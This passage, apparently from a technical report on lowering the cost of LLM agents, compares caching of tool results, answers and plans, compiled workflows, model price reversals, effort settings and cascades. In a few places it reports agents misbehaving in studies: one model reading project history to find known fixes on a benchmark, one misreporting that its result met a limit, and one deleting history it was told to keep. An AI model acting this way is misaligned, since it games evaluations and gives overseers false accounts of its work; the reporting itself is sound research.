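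Song proposes compressing a text once, in the same way for every question, and caching the result. This was the cheapest option in all 16 tests on documents of 12,000 to 25,000 tokens, with ten questions each. On average, it cost 49% less than caching the full text and 64% less than compressing it for each question, assuming a cache read price of 0.1. Song also advises keeping the compressed text above 3,500 tokens because of cache misses on short prefixes. Above that length, answer quality stayed within 0.05 of that achieved with the full text.

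In a further test, an agent handled 50 retail customer-service tasks. Compressing the prompt separately for each question cost 40% more than leaving it uncompressed, because the rewritten prompts triggered cache writes that no later call could use. Compressing once was the cheapest method, and the agent completed 36 of the 50 tasks, the same number as with the full text. On an office assistant with 94,000 tokens of tool descriptions, however, compressing for each question saved about 31%, while compressing once saved 52%. According to Song, the harm from compressing for each question depends on how much of the cached prefix it changes.

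## Reusing answers, plans and tool results

Prompt caching makes a model call cheaper. A scaffold can also store finished work and reuse it without calling the model. This can save more, but it can also introduce errors, whereas a prompt cache failure raises the bill without affecting the answer. If the scaffold retrieves the wrong entry, the agent continues with a wrong result that looks like any other.

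The table lists four kinds of cache, roughly in order of how much harm a bad entry can do.

| What the cache stores | Lookup key | What comes back | How a hit goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results | Tool name and exact arguments | The earlier output | The data has changed since |
| Answers | Similarity to an earlier question | The earlier answer | Similar questions need different answers |
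| Plans | A keyword for the type of task | A template that a small model adapts | The template doesn't fit the new task |
| Code | The type of request | A program that carries out the steps | The program treats something variable as fixed, or an outside system has changed |

### Tool results

Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *ToolCaching* that over 40% of the tool calls in a movie-recommendation dataset were repeats. For example, a user who asks for the top five films and then for the top five science-fiction films can trigger several identical look-ups.

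Reusing these results saves less than the figure suggests, because the model still has to request the tool and read its output. The scaffold avoids only the tool's fee and delay, about half a cent and one or two seconds for a web search. It skips a model call only if the tool itself runs a model, as a video captioner does.

Commands are unsuitable for caching. If the scaffold stored the result of "send Mike a message", a second request would return the old confirmation without sending anything. Zhai and colleagues exclude commands and suggest keeping real-time data for 60 seconds, computed results for 300 seconds and static knowledge for an hour. They use a language model to assign these categories, with nearly 90% accuracy. At that accuracy, some commands could be mislabelled and never run, so developers should probably label each tool's operations by hand.

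An agent can also make its own cached data obsolete. If it reads a file, edits it and reads it again, both read calls have the same name and arguments, so a simple cache returns the old text. *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using the whole sequence of earlier tool calls as the cache key. It had hit rates of up to 70% and cut median tool-call time by a factor of up to 6.9. However, these results come from training runs in which several copies of an agent attempted the same task from the same prompt. An agent in ordinary use will rarely repeat an entire history, so it may be more practical to delete the stored reads whenever the agent changes something.

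### Answers to similar questions

Semantic caching reuses an answer when a new question resembles an old one. A small model turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cache finds the earlier question with the most similar embedding and returns its answer if the similarity is above a threshold.

Questions can have similar meanings but different answers, such as how to pause a subscription and how to cancel it. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) gives a similarity of 0.91 for "check email" and "send email". It gives about 0.65 for "Check NVDA price" and "What's NVDA trading at?", which ask for the same thing. Any similarity threshold low enough to accept the second pair also accepts the first.

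In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) replayed 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 search queries at different thresholds. The percentages below are shares of all requests.

| Threshold | Chat: hits | Chat: wrong answers | Search: hits | Search: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

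On the chat prompts, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the number of hits, but the measured error rate stayed at about 7% of hits. Faulty labels may partly explain why the rate didn't fall. A human check found that the benchmarks' labels were unreliable for very similar questions, so the true error rates are lower than the measured ones.

Operators can instead set a limit on wrong answers and let the cache adjust. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) propose a method for this, Surplus, in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*. With wrong answers limited to 1% of requests, Surplus answered 25.5% of chat prompts and 6.9% of search queries from the cache, and it stayed within the limit in every test. A fixed threshold of 0.97 gave wrong answers to about 5% of requests in the worst case. An earlier method, vCache, mostly stayed within the limit but had fewer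 hits, because it learns a separate rule for each stored answer and needs several labelled examples before it can reuse that answer.

A second model can also check doubtful matches before the cache returns them. In Xin and Abouelseoud's tests, an off-the-shelf checker raised the hit rate on chat prompts by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points at the same error rate, but did worse than a plain threshold on search queries. After it was trained on examples from the same traffic, the checker beat the threshold at all 18 settings tested.

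Reusing answers is harder for agents because their requests depend on earlier turns and outside data. *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026) reports that, for follow-up questions in conversations, similarity was a weak guide to whether reuse was acceptable, scoring 0.62 to 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines*, Merchant, Bhure and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 80 questions about industrial equipment. The cache answered 36 of them, and 9 of those answers were wrong. Many errors came from questions that differed only in a detail, such as "Chiller 6" instead of "Chiller 9". The true number of wrong answers may be higher, because the researchers counted an answer as correct whenever the cache held a matching question, even if it returned the answer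 to a different one.

### When a cache pays for itself

Let h be the share of requests that hit the cache, s the saving per hit, c the lookup cost per request, e the share of all requests that get a wrong answer from the cache, and L the average cost of a wrong answer. The cache saves money when

hs > c + eL.

Suppose that for a support assistant, each model call costs 3 cents, each lookup costs 0.01 cents, and each wrong answer costs an average of 50 cents in repeat enquiries and staff time. The chat figures above then give these results per 1,000 requests, after deducting $0.10 for lookups.

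| Setting | Hit rate | Saved on calls | Cost of errors | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.80 | 99.7% | $29.91 | $57.00 | −$27.19 |
| Threshold 0.97 | 72.8% | $21.84 | $25.80 | −$4.06 |
| Threshold 0.99 | 36.1% | $10.83 | $13.40 | −$2.67 |
| Surplus, 1% limit | 25.5% | $7.65 | at most $5.00 | at least +$2.55 |

The cache with the highest hit rate loses the most money, but this result is sensitive to the error rate. If half the recorded errors at 0.80 were labelling mistakes, that setting would gain $1.31, so operators need to measure errors on their own traffic. Cuts in model prices reduce s without reducing L, so a cache can start losing money even if its hit rate and error rate stay the same.

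Computing costs alone rarely rule out caching. *LaCache* (2026) describes a cache that checks each candidate answer by generating the first few tokens of a fresh one. If a full answer costs D, the check costs k and a share a of candidates pass, the cache breaks even at a hit rate of c/(aD − k), ignoring errors. In the support example, the break-even hit rate is 0.4% if a check costs a tenth of an answer and candidates pass at the paper's default rate of 92.8%.

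A very high hit rate can be a sign that a cache is returning wrong answers. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) proves that if a cache has a hit rate of h but could correctly answer only a share g of requests, at least 1 − g/h of its hits must be wrong. For example, if 30% of requests are real repeats and the hit rate is 60%, at least half the hits are wrong.

### Agentic plan caching

Two tasks can need the same steps even when their answers differ. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) stores those steps for reuse. The method applies to agents in which a "planner" model chooses each step and a smaller "actor" model, which has access to the data, carries it out.

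Suppose the task is to find Costco's working capital ratio for 2019. The planner gets the company's current assets and current liabilities from the actor, then divides the assets by the liabilities. After a successful run, simple rules remove the lengthy reasoning from the log, and a small model removes names and numbers. The cache stores the remaining template under the keyword "working capital ratio".

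When someone asks for Best Buy's ratio for 2021, a small model extracts a keyword from the question, and the scaffold checks the cache for an exact match. If there is one, a small planner fills in the cached template with the new company and year. The actor looks up the figures, and the small planner calculates the ratio, which is 1.19. If there is no match, the large planner does the planning instead, and the scaffold adds a new template to the cache.

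Zhang, Wornow and colleagues compared plan caching with always using the large planner and always using the small one. In the main tests, GPT-4o was the large planner, and Llama-3.1-8B was both the small planner and the actor. Each cell shows total cost and accuracy.

| Benchmark | Large planner | Small planner | Plan caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (company accounts) | $4.03 / 91.0% | $0.21 / 54.0% | $1.86 / 85.5% |
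| TabMWP (maths with tables) | $3.35 / 83.0% | $0.19 / 55.5% | $2.03 / 82.0% |
| QASPER (research papers) | $2.14 / 58.0% | $0.21 / 53.0% | $0.78 / 57.0% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | $1.14 / 64.5% | $0.65 / 48.4% | $0.85 / 61.3% |
| AIME 2025 | $1.34 / 61.3% | $0.60 / 48.4% | $0.81 / 58.1% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | $69.02 / 37.6% | $3.16 / 19.4% | $16.27 / 37.0% |

On average, plan caching cut costs by 50.31% and kept 96.61% of the large planner's accuracy. Extracting keywords and creating templates made up about 1% of the cost. Running time also fell by an average of 27.28%, but this figure comes from a single test on 100 FinanceBench questions.

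Two other baselines also reused past work, but were much less accurate on cache hits than on misses. Semantic caching returned old responses to similar questions, which fails when the answer depends on a particular company's accounts. Full-history caching gave the small planner the complete log of an earlier run as an example. The planner struggled with these long, unfiltered logs. This method was 72% accurate on FinanceBench and cost slightly more than plan caching.

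The paper's test of different cache sizes suggests that plan caching was less accurate on hits than on misses, although the paper says accuracy was about equal. On FinanceBench, increasing the cache size from one template to 100 raised the hit rate from 2% to 46%, while accuracy fell from 92% to 85.5%. That implies that a question was about 15 percentage points less likely to be answered correctly when it hit the cache. The templates still helped a great deal, since the small planner alone was only 54% accurate.

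Whether plan caching is worthwhile depends on the value of a correct answer. On the 200 FinanceBench questions, it saved $2.17 and lost 11 correct answers, or about 20 cents saved per lost answer. Few people who need a correct financial figure would accept that. On GAIA, it saved $52.75 and lost one correct answer. The choice of small planner also matters. With Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy on FinanceBench was 90% and the cost fell to $1.66.

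Accepting similar keywords instead of exact matches is a worse trade-off. Lowering the similarity threshold from 80% to 60% saved another 22 cents on FinanceBench but gave 12 fewer correct answers.

Studies from 2026 have tested parts or variants of the method rather than repeating the original experiment. Basu tried a similar keyword step on short requests to personal assistants, but it succeeded on only 0–12% of them because a request such as "NVDA price?" contains too few words. Basu instead built the key from an action and a target, such as "retrieve" and "email", and left the sender's name to be filled in later. A small classifier chose the right key for 91.1% of requests on an easy benchmark with eight categories, but for only 55.3% on a more realistic one with 20. On the harder benchmark, a confidence threshold strict enough to remove all errors let the cache handle only 9 of 280 requests.

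### Turning repeated procedures into code

If a task recurs often enough, a model can write a program for it once, and the program can handle later requests with few or no model calls. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three tasks in a simulated set of apps: following certain artists, moving an alarm, and deleting songs by release date. An agent wrote a program for each task from the logs of 14 to 17 successful runs. Of the 49 steps in the three programs, 46 were ordinary code and three called a small model to choose from a list.

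The programs solved all 30 test cases, and the original agent solved 29. The median program run cost 98 times less ($0.000023 instead of $0.002276) and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. A program pays for itself after C/(a − r) runs, where C is the cost of producing the logs and the program, a is the cost of an agent run and r is the cost of a program run. For the artist task, that is $0.110/($0.002247 − $0.000023), or 50 runs. The other two tasks needed 41 and 31 runs.

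These figures leave out human review. If someone earning $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking the artist program, the break-even point rises to about 4,500 runs. For an agent that costs $3 per run, the same review would pay for itself by the fourth run. Converting an agent's work into code therefore makes most sense for tasks that are expensive or very frequent.

The usual error is to treat a variable detail as fixed. When the compiling agent saw only one log, its alarm program solved four of ten test cases and its song program two, because nothing in the log showed which details could change. With three logs, its programs solved all ten. However, every test request combined new data with an instruction that appeared in the full set of logs, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar requests.

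A program can reduce this risk by recognising cases it doesn't cover. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe another system, PreAct, that hands control back to the agent when the screen doesn't match the expected one. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) cut a payment-request task from 34 tool calls to 11, and the result passed 15 of 21 tests. The system rejected another task because the logs left it unclear how to carry out an irreversible step. *Compiled AI* (2026) requires every program to pass security, syntax, execution and accuracy checks before use.

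Programs can also replace semantic caching for prompts that follow a pattern. On 10,000 prompts with the same structure but different details, the cache in *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) had a hit rate of over 97%, with about 2% wrong. Every hit from GPTCache, a standard semantic cache, was wrong, because no two prompts had the same correct response.

### Outdated entries

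A cached answer can match the question and still be out of date. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) estimates a half-life for each type of content from web pages downloaded repeatedly over seven days. The half-life, H, is the time after which a page has a 50% chance of having changed. In the simpler version of the paper's system, FreshCache, an answer of age t has an estimated chance of 1 − 2^(−1.5t/H) of being outdated. The system reuses the answer only if this chance is at most 10%, which gives the age limits below.

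| Content | Half-life | Oldest answer reused |
|---|---|---|
| Historical facts and definitions | 22 days | 2.2 days |
| Company and policy facts | 16 days | 1.6 days |
| Financial and other news | 15 hours | 91 minutes |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes |

The half-lives count any change to a page's main text, so even pages of historical facts have a half-life of 22 days. In a check of 396 changes, a small language model classified 34.3% as affecting the answer, so the limits are cautious. After 24 hours, 3.3% of FreshCache's hits relied on a page that had changed, compared with 14.9% for a semantic cache with a fixed lifetime for each type of content. This measure doesn't count answers to the wrong question, though, and FreshCache accepts matches with a similarity of only 0.40. An extra check on names caught 15 of 20 deliberately difficult mismatches.

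Relative dates need separate treatment because "yesterday" refers to a different date each day. Merchant and colleagues convert such phrases into actual dates before storing an answer, and bypass the cache for questions about the current state of a machine. In *AGENTPERF03-BP04 Establish efficient agent caching and data access patterns*, AWS warns against giving every cached item the same lifetime, since a stock price goes out of date much sooner than a company description.

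### Answers that belong to someone else

If two customers ask "what is my balance?", a shared cache that compares only the text of questions will give the second customer the first one's balance. Raising the similarity threshold can't prevent this, because the questions are identical. *Safety as Computation* (2026) proves more generally that, at any threshold below 1, a semantic cache can give one customer an answer derived from personal data that only another customer is allowed to see.

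The cache key therefore has to include the user or their access rights. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends that every request carry a token identifying the customer, and that every component, including the cache, check that token before returning data. Separate caches lower the hit rate because users no longer share cached answers, but answers based entirely on public information can stay in a shared cache.

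Plan templates should contain less private data than full answers, but they may still be unsafe to share. In agentic plan caching, a small language model removes names and numbers, and it may miss some. Even a template without them can reveal how a company works.

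## Choosing between a small and a large model for a whole task

Stored answers and plans help only with work that resembles earlier work. New work requires a model, and model prices vary widely. In November's price list, GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra for every kind of token. As with Agents A and B, the cost per solved task also depends on how many tokens each model uses and how often it succeeds. If Sol used twice as many tokens per attempt as Astra and succeeded half as often, the two would cost the same per solved task.

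### When the cheaper model costs more

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the list prices of eight reasoning models (input price plus output price) with what the models actually cost to run on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and providers bill these thinking tokens as output even if the user never sees them. In 55 of the 252 comparisons between two models on one set (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more.

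Gemini 3 Flash had a lower list price than GPT-5.2 ($3.50 against $15.75), but it cost more to run on the nine sets ($643 against $527). On one competition problem that both models solved in much the same way, Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749 thinking tokens and GPT-5.2 used 461. When Chen and colleagues excluded thinking tokens from the cost, the average number of reversals, where the model with the lower list price cost more, fell from 6.1 to 1.8 per set, out of 28 comparisons.

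The risk is somewhat lower than 21.8%. By the costs in the paper's appendix, 25 of the 55 reversals involved Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that ran without extended thinking. In the most extreme one, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku despite a 42% lower list price. Another 16 reversals came from two pairs of models with similar list prices: GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ($15.75 and $14), and Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash ($3.60 and $3.50). Without Haiku and these two pairs, 14 reversals remain in 171 comparisons, or 8%. But four of those 14 were between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the model with the lower list price can cost more even when the list prices differ by a factor of 4.5.

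With agents, the number of turns can also make the model with the lower list price cost more. A May 2026 revision by Chen and colleagues added agent tasks and found such reversals in 32% of comparisons, with some models taking ten times as many turns as others on the same task. The models also changed (the main example now uses GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.2), so the agent tasks may not explain the whole increase. If the nine original sets still had 55 reversals, the three new ones would have about 52 in 84 comparisons, meaning the model with the lower list price would cost more in over half of them.

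Failures widen the differences in cost further. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, the cost per solved task ranged from $0.72 for GPT-5.6 Luna to $39.54 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from Google's lower-priced line. OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra cost $17.46 per solved task, less than half as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash, although it was allowed 40 steps and the other models 20.

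In other agent studies, costs followed list prices fairly closely. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), also about computer use, reports costs from $0.26 per run for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to $3.26 for Kimi K3, and price per token explained them better than the number of steps. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), four of five models typically used between 75,000 and 84,000 tokens on the same software task, while costs differed by a factor of 11. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a data-analysis task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM-4.7-Flash, a 154-fold difference that is about as wide as the range of list prices in the study.

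These results are compatible because models commonly differ in token use by a factor of two to ten, which can cancel a fourfold gap in price but not a hundredfold one. List price is therefore a good guide to which model will cost less only when the prices are far apart. The last three studies measured cost per run rather than cost per solved task, so a high failure rate could still change their rankings.

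### How much the model reasons

A model's cost can vary widely with its effort setting. In Smékal's experiment, Kimi K3 cost more than four times as much at maximum effort as at low effort.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models on two sets of exam questions and two agent benchmarks. To measure wasted effort, they looked at the tasks that a model solved at every effort setting. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased, and its average number of calls from 14.7 to 28.4. In the most extreme case, a model's highest setting cost 42 times as much as its lowest.

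Turning reasoning off can cost more than leaving it on low. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task instead of the 5.4 it made on low, and the bill was 4.6 times as high. The model saved reasoning tokens but took more turns, and it had to process the history again on each one.

Models usually solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but not always. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it solved five tasks it had failed before and failed eight it had solved. Each task ran only once per setting, and a smaller test with four runs per task suggested that chance alone would produce about as many such failures, so they don't show that extra effort makes a model worse.

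Some of the apparent gains from higher effort came from looking up the answer. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history could contain the correct fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the solve rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%. More effort can still help. In robot control, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) found that more reasoning raised the success rate of every model shown, though it also led to more turns and longer ones.

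When a request doesn't set an effort level, the model uses its default, which varies by model. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 models defaulted to medium effort, while Anthropic's documentation lists high as the default for Claude Sonnet 5. An operator who switches models without setting a level may also change the effort.

In Moon's main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 attempted each of 30 competition maths problems five times with effort set to high and five times with no setting. The documented default is high, so the two should have been equivalent. The explicit setting cost 8.0 cents per call and the default 7.0 cents, with accuracy of 92.7% and 91.3%. The 95% interval for the cost difference, 0.2 to 2.0 cents, excludes zero. However, the explicit request was always queued first, and a single 39-cent call accounts for about a quarter of the difference. The experiment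 shows how noisy reasoning costs are, but it can't show the benefit of higher effort.

Moon also ran two other models once on each problem. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of the 30 at 2.3 cents per problem, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents per problem. Claude Fable 5 cost $5.78 more in total, or $2.89 for each extra correct answer. With so few problems, a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

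### The argument for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Nvidia, argues that most calls in an agent should go to models small enough to run on an ordinary consumer device. In 2025, that meant most models with under 10 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model).

The argument for small models is that most of an agent's calls are narrow and repetitive, such as choosing a tool, filling in its arguments or extracting a fact in a fixed format. The scaffold's instructions confine a general-purpose model to a small part of its abilities, so the operator pays for many abilities the agent never uses. Small models have also become good at these narrow tasks. Salesforce's xLAM-2, with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. Belcak and colleagues estimate that running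 a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

Small models also take little compute to specialise. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, takes a few GPU-hours, and the examples come from the agent's logs. Belcak and colleagues suggest recording the model calls, removing private data, grouping similar calls and fine-tuning a small model for each group on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. They would keep a large model for open conversation and general reasoning.

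Critics reply that a large model of the same generation will always understand language better, however narrow the task. Belcak and colleagues answer that fine-tuning can close the gap on a particular task, that a small model can reason for longer because it uses less compute per token, and that agents divide hard problems into simple steps anyway. The last answer is the least convincing, because something has to divide the problem correctly, and in debugging, working out the steps is often the hard part.

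Small differences in reliability also compound over a run. If a task takes 50 calls and any error ruins it, a model that gets 99.9% of calls right completes 95% of tasks, and one that gets 99% right completes 61%. Agents often notice and correct their mistakes, so the real gap should be smaller. But Belcak and colleagues mostly cite evidence about single calls, which can't show that a small model is good enough for a whole task.

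The cost of errors matters too. Suppose the small model costs c per task and succeeds with probability s, the large model costs C and succeeds with probability S, and each failure costs L. If nobody retries, the large model is the better choice when C + (1 − S)L is less than c + (1 − s)L, or equivalently when

L > (C − c)/(S − s).

In *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, Mahmood (2026) derives this threshold for a provider that loses money when a dissatisfied user gives up. For Agents A and B in the first section, the threshold is 73 cents, the cost of each extra solved task. If a small model costs 5 cents and succeeds 95% of the time, and a large one costs $1 and succeeds 98% of the time, the threshold is about $32. A mistake in sorting a support email might cost less than that, while a mistake in changing a payroll system would cost more.

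Each additional specialised model needs a server, which may be idle much of the time, and staff to maintain it. If the server costs $1,500 a month and each call saves one cent, the operator needs 150,000 calls a month to break even, before counting staff time. Belcak and colleagues accept this objection and say the better choice depends on the case, though they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to favour small models.

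The claim that narrowing the job helps has better support. In the robot-control tests, a scaffold with ready-made routines cut the cost per episode by 36–39% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which needed less trial and error. The same routines raised the cost for the strongest models by up to 7%, because the routines added text to their input and the models took about as many turns as before.

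### Routers and cascades

An operator can use different models for different tasks. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys the two main ways of dividing the work. A router uses the task's description to choose a model before the work begins. A cascade starts with a cheap model and passes the task to a more expensive one if the result fails a check.

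FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early cascade. It sends a question up a series of models until one gives an adequate answer. As Moon points out, it treats the price of a question on each model as known in advance. The same three researchers later helped show, in the work on price reversal, that this assumption is unreliable.

RouteLLM routes each question to either a strong or a weak model. According to Moslem and Kelleher, it was trained on comparisons of two models' answers, some made by people on the website Chatbot Arena and others by a language model. It estimates the probability that the strong model would answer a new question better. Its developers tried four designs, and the most efficient used matrix factorisation, a technique from recommendation systems that represents questions and models as short lists of numbers.

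Both systems were built for single questions. An agent's task is harder to judge in advance, because the router must predict from a short description whether a small model will get through dozens of turns. As the first section showed, even experts' estimates of difficulty predict an agent's token use only weakly. When Sun and colleagues let models choose their own effort level from the task description, the choices had no consistent advantage over random ones. A cascade avoids this prediction by checking the finished work, but it spends compute on every failed attempt and depends on the check being accurate.

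### When to try the small model first

Suppose a perfect check costs nothing. A cascade always pays c for the small model's attempt, and pays C for the large model only when the small one fails. Its expected cost is c + (1 − s)C. Using the large model alone costs C, so the cascade is cheaper when

c + (1 − s)C < C, or equivalently s > c/C.

Trying the small model first and rerunning its failures on the large one saves money if the small model's success rate exceeds the ratio of its cost per attempt to the large model's. If an attempt costs $0.50 with the small model and $2.00 with the large one, the small model has to solve more than 25% of tasks. If it solves 60%, the average cost per task is $0.50 + 0.4 × $2.00 = $1.30, a saving of 35% over using only the large model. If checking the small model's result costs k, the threshold rises to (c + k)/C, where c and C are the costs of an attempt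 with the small and large models.

Both costs have to be measured per attempt, not per token, because a small model that takes 100 unproductive turns before failing can have a surprisingly high c.

Mahmood concludes that cascades are seldom the best policy, which seems to contradict this rule. The difference is that Mahmood's model allows retries, each with the same chance of success as the first attempt. Retrying the small model until it succeeds then costs c/s on average, and retrying the large one costs C/S. One small attempt followed by the large model costs

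c + (1 − s)C/S = s × (c/s) + (1 − s) × (C/S).

If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, the expected cost of trying the small model once and switching to the large one after a failure would be a weighted average of the two models' costs per success. That average can never be lower than both, so the operator would do better to pick the model with the lower cost per success and stay with it. In practice, failures cluster on certain tasks, so switching to a larger model after a failure can be better than retrying with the small one.

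Sun and colleagues tested a cascade that changes the effort setting instead of the model. The model tries each task at its lowest setting and, if the benchmark marks the result as wrong, tries again at its highest. Compared with always using the highest setting, the median saving was 25% on competition maths, 42% on science questions and 16% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, costs fell for four models and rose for the other four. Success rates matched or exceeded those of the highest setting in every test.

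The comparison of success rates isn't quite fair, because this policy retries every task it fails, while the fixed setting allows only one attempt. If the check is always correct, retrying can't lower the number of tasks solved.

### What an imperfect check changes

A real check makes two kinds of error: it rejects some correct results and accepts some wrong ones. Let a be the share of all small-model results that it accepts, right or wrong. The large model handles the rest, so the cascade costs c + (1 − a)C and is cheaper than the large model alone when

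a > c/C.

This test uses the acceptance rate instead of the success rate. A check that accepts every answer, right or wrong, passes it easily, so a low bill no longer shows that the cascade works.

The table applies this to 100 tasks, where each attempt costs $0.50 with the small model and $2.00 with the large one. The small model solves 60 of the tasks. The large model would solve 55 of those 60 and 20 of the other 40.

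| Check | Tasks passed to the large model | Total cost | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, large model only | 100 | $200 | 75 | $2.67 |
| Perfect | 40 | $130 | 80 | $1.63 |
| Accepts 90% of correct results and 30% of wrong ones | 34 | $118 | 73.5 | $1.61 |
| Accepts 90% of correct results and 60% of wrong ones | 22 | $94 | 67.5 | $1.39 |
| Accepts 50% of correct results and no wrong ones | 70 | $190 | 77.5 | $2.45 |
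| Accepts everything | 0 | $50 | 60 | $0.83 |

A check that is too strict wastes money, which the operator will see on the bill, while one that is too lenient saves money but lets wrong results through. Even the cost per solved task falls as the check gets more lenient, because each wrong result it accepts avoids a $2.00 attempt that might also have failed. The operator therefore has to estimate what a wrong result costs. Replacing the check that accepts 60% of wrong results with a perfect one costs $36 more and solves 12.5 more tasks, so it is worthwhile if a wrong result costs more than about $2.90.

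An agent can check its own work when no perfect check is available, but it can miss failures. Sun and colleagues describe a DNA-design task in which GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort, reported that its result met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's test showed that it didn't. In a task that involved cleaning up a code repository, GLM-5.2 did more checking at maximum effort than at a lower setting, but it also deleted part of the history that the task required it to keep. In general, agents checked more at higher effort even on tasks that they failed at both settings.

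### A cascade tested on bug reports

Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, measured how much a cascade might cut the cost of running a coding agent. They ran 36 open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified with the same scaffold. The best model with fewer than 40 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved 61.2% of the tasks. For the cascade, they chose the weaker GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) as the small model and GLM-4.7 (355 billion) as the large one, because the Qwen models took many more turns than GLM-4.7-Flash and so cost more per task.

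| Experts' estimate of the time needed | Tasks | Solved by GLM-4.7-Flash | Solved by GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 62% | 77% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 36% | 68% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 2% | 36% |

In the cascade, the small model works on each task up to a time limit. If it runs out of time, produces no usable fix or fails the benchmark's tests, the large model starts the task from scratch. Zhou and colleagues calculated the results from recorded runs of the 466 tasks that had complete records for both models. They measured compute in GPU-hours, the running time multiplied by the number of GPUs. The table shows the cascade at its best time limit.

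| Policy | GPU-hours | Saving | Tasks solved | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 2,585 | – | 71.2% | 41.6 minutes |
| Cascade | 2,160 | 16.4% | 73.4% | 84.5 minutes |
| Router with perfect difficulty labels | 2,122 | 17.9% | 73.4% | not given |

Most of the saving came from the easiest group of tasks, where GPU-hours fell by a third, from 821 to 546. On all other tasks, GPU-hours fell by 8.5%.

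These figures also allow a test of the cascade rule. The hours and times imply that the large model ran on eight processors and are consistent with the small model running on one. If so, the small model's attempts used about 440 GPU-hours, or 17% of what the large model used alone. The small model solved roughly 44% of the tasks, far above the 17% threshold, so the rule correctly predicts that the cascade saves compute. But when applied to average GPU-hours per task, the formula predicts a saving of about 27%, while the actual saving was 16.4%. The saving was smaller because the tasks that the small model solved would have taken the large model about a quarter fewer GPU-hours than average. Operators who estimate savings from averages will probably overestimate them for the same reason.

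Zhou and colleagues argue that running time is a useful sign of difficulty. However, the best time limit in their experiment was 120 minutes, the maximum for any run, so the timeout stopped nothing early and the useful sorting came from the benchmark's tests. Shorter limits saved less.

The comparison with the router is of limited use because the simulated router used only the experts' difficulty labels, with no information about which tasks the small model would solve. It sent the hard tasks straight to the large model and treated the others as the cascade did, including a second attempt after failed tests. So the two policies differed on only 38 tasks, and skipping the small model on those saved 38 GPU-hours. A router that could predict the small model's failures would save far more, but nobody knows how to build one.

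These results are hard to apply mainly because a deployed agent doesn't have the benchmark's tests. Those tests come from the project developers' own fix, so they exist only after the problem has been solved. An operator might instead use the project's older tests, a human reviewer or another model, but each will accept some wrong fixes. If the cascade accepted every fix that the small model finished in time, it would deliver most of that model's failures to the user.

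No one ran the cascade itself. The results combine one recorded run per model and task, so some of the rise from 71.2% to 73.4% may be luck, and some comes from giving failed tasks a second attempt. The 34 tasks without complete records included 7 of the 45 hard ones but 4 of the 194 easy ones, which slightly favours the cascade. Costs were calculated as if each task had the processors to itself, although up to 30 tasks ran at once, so the actual percentage of money saved could be different.

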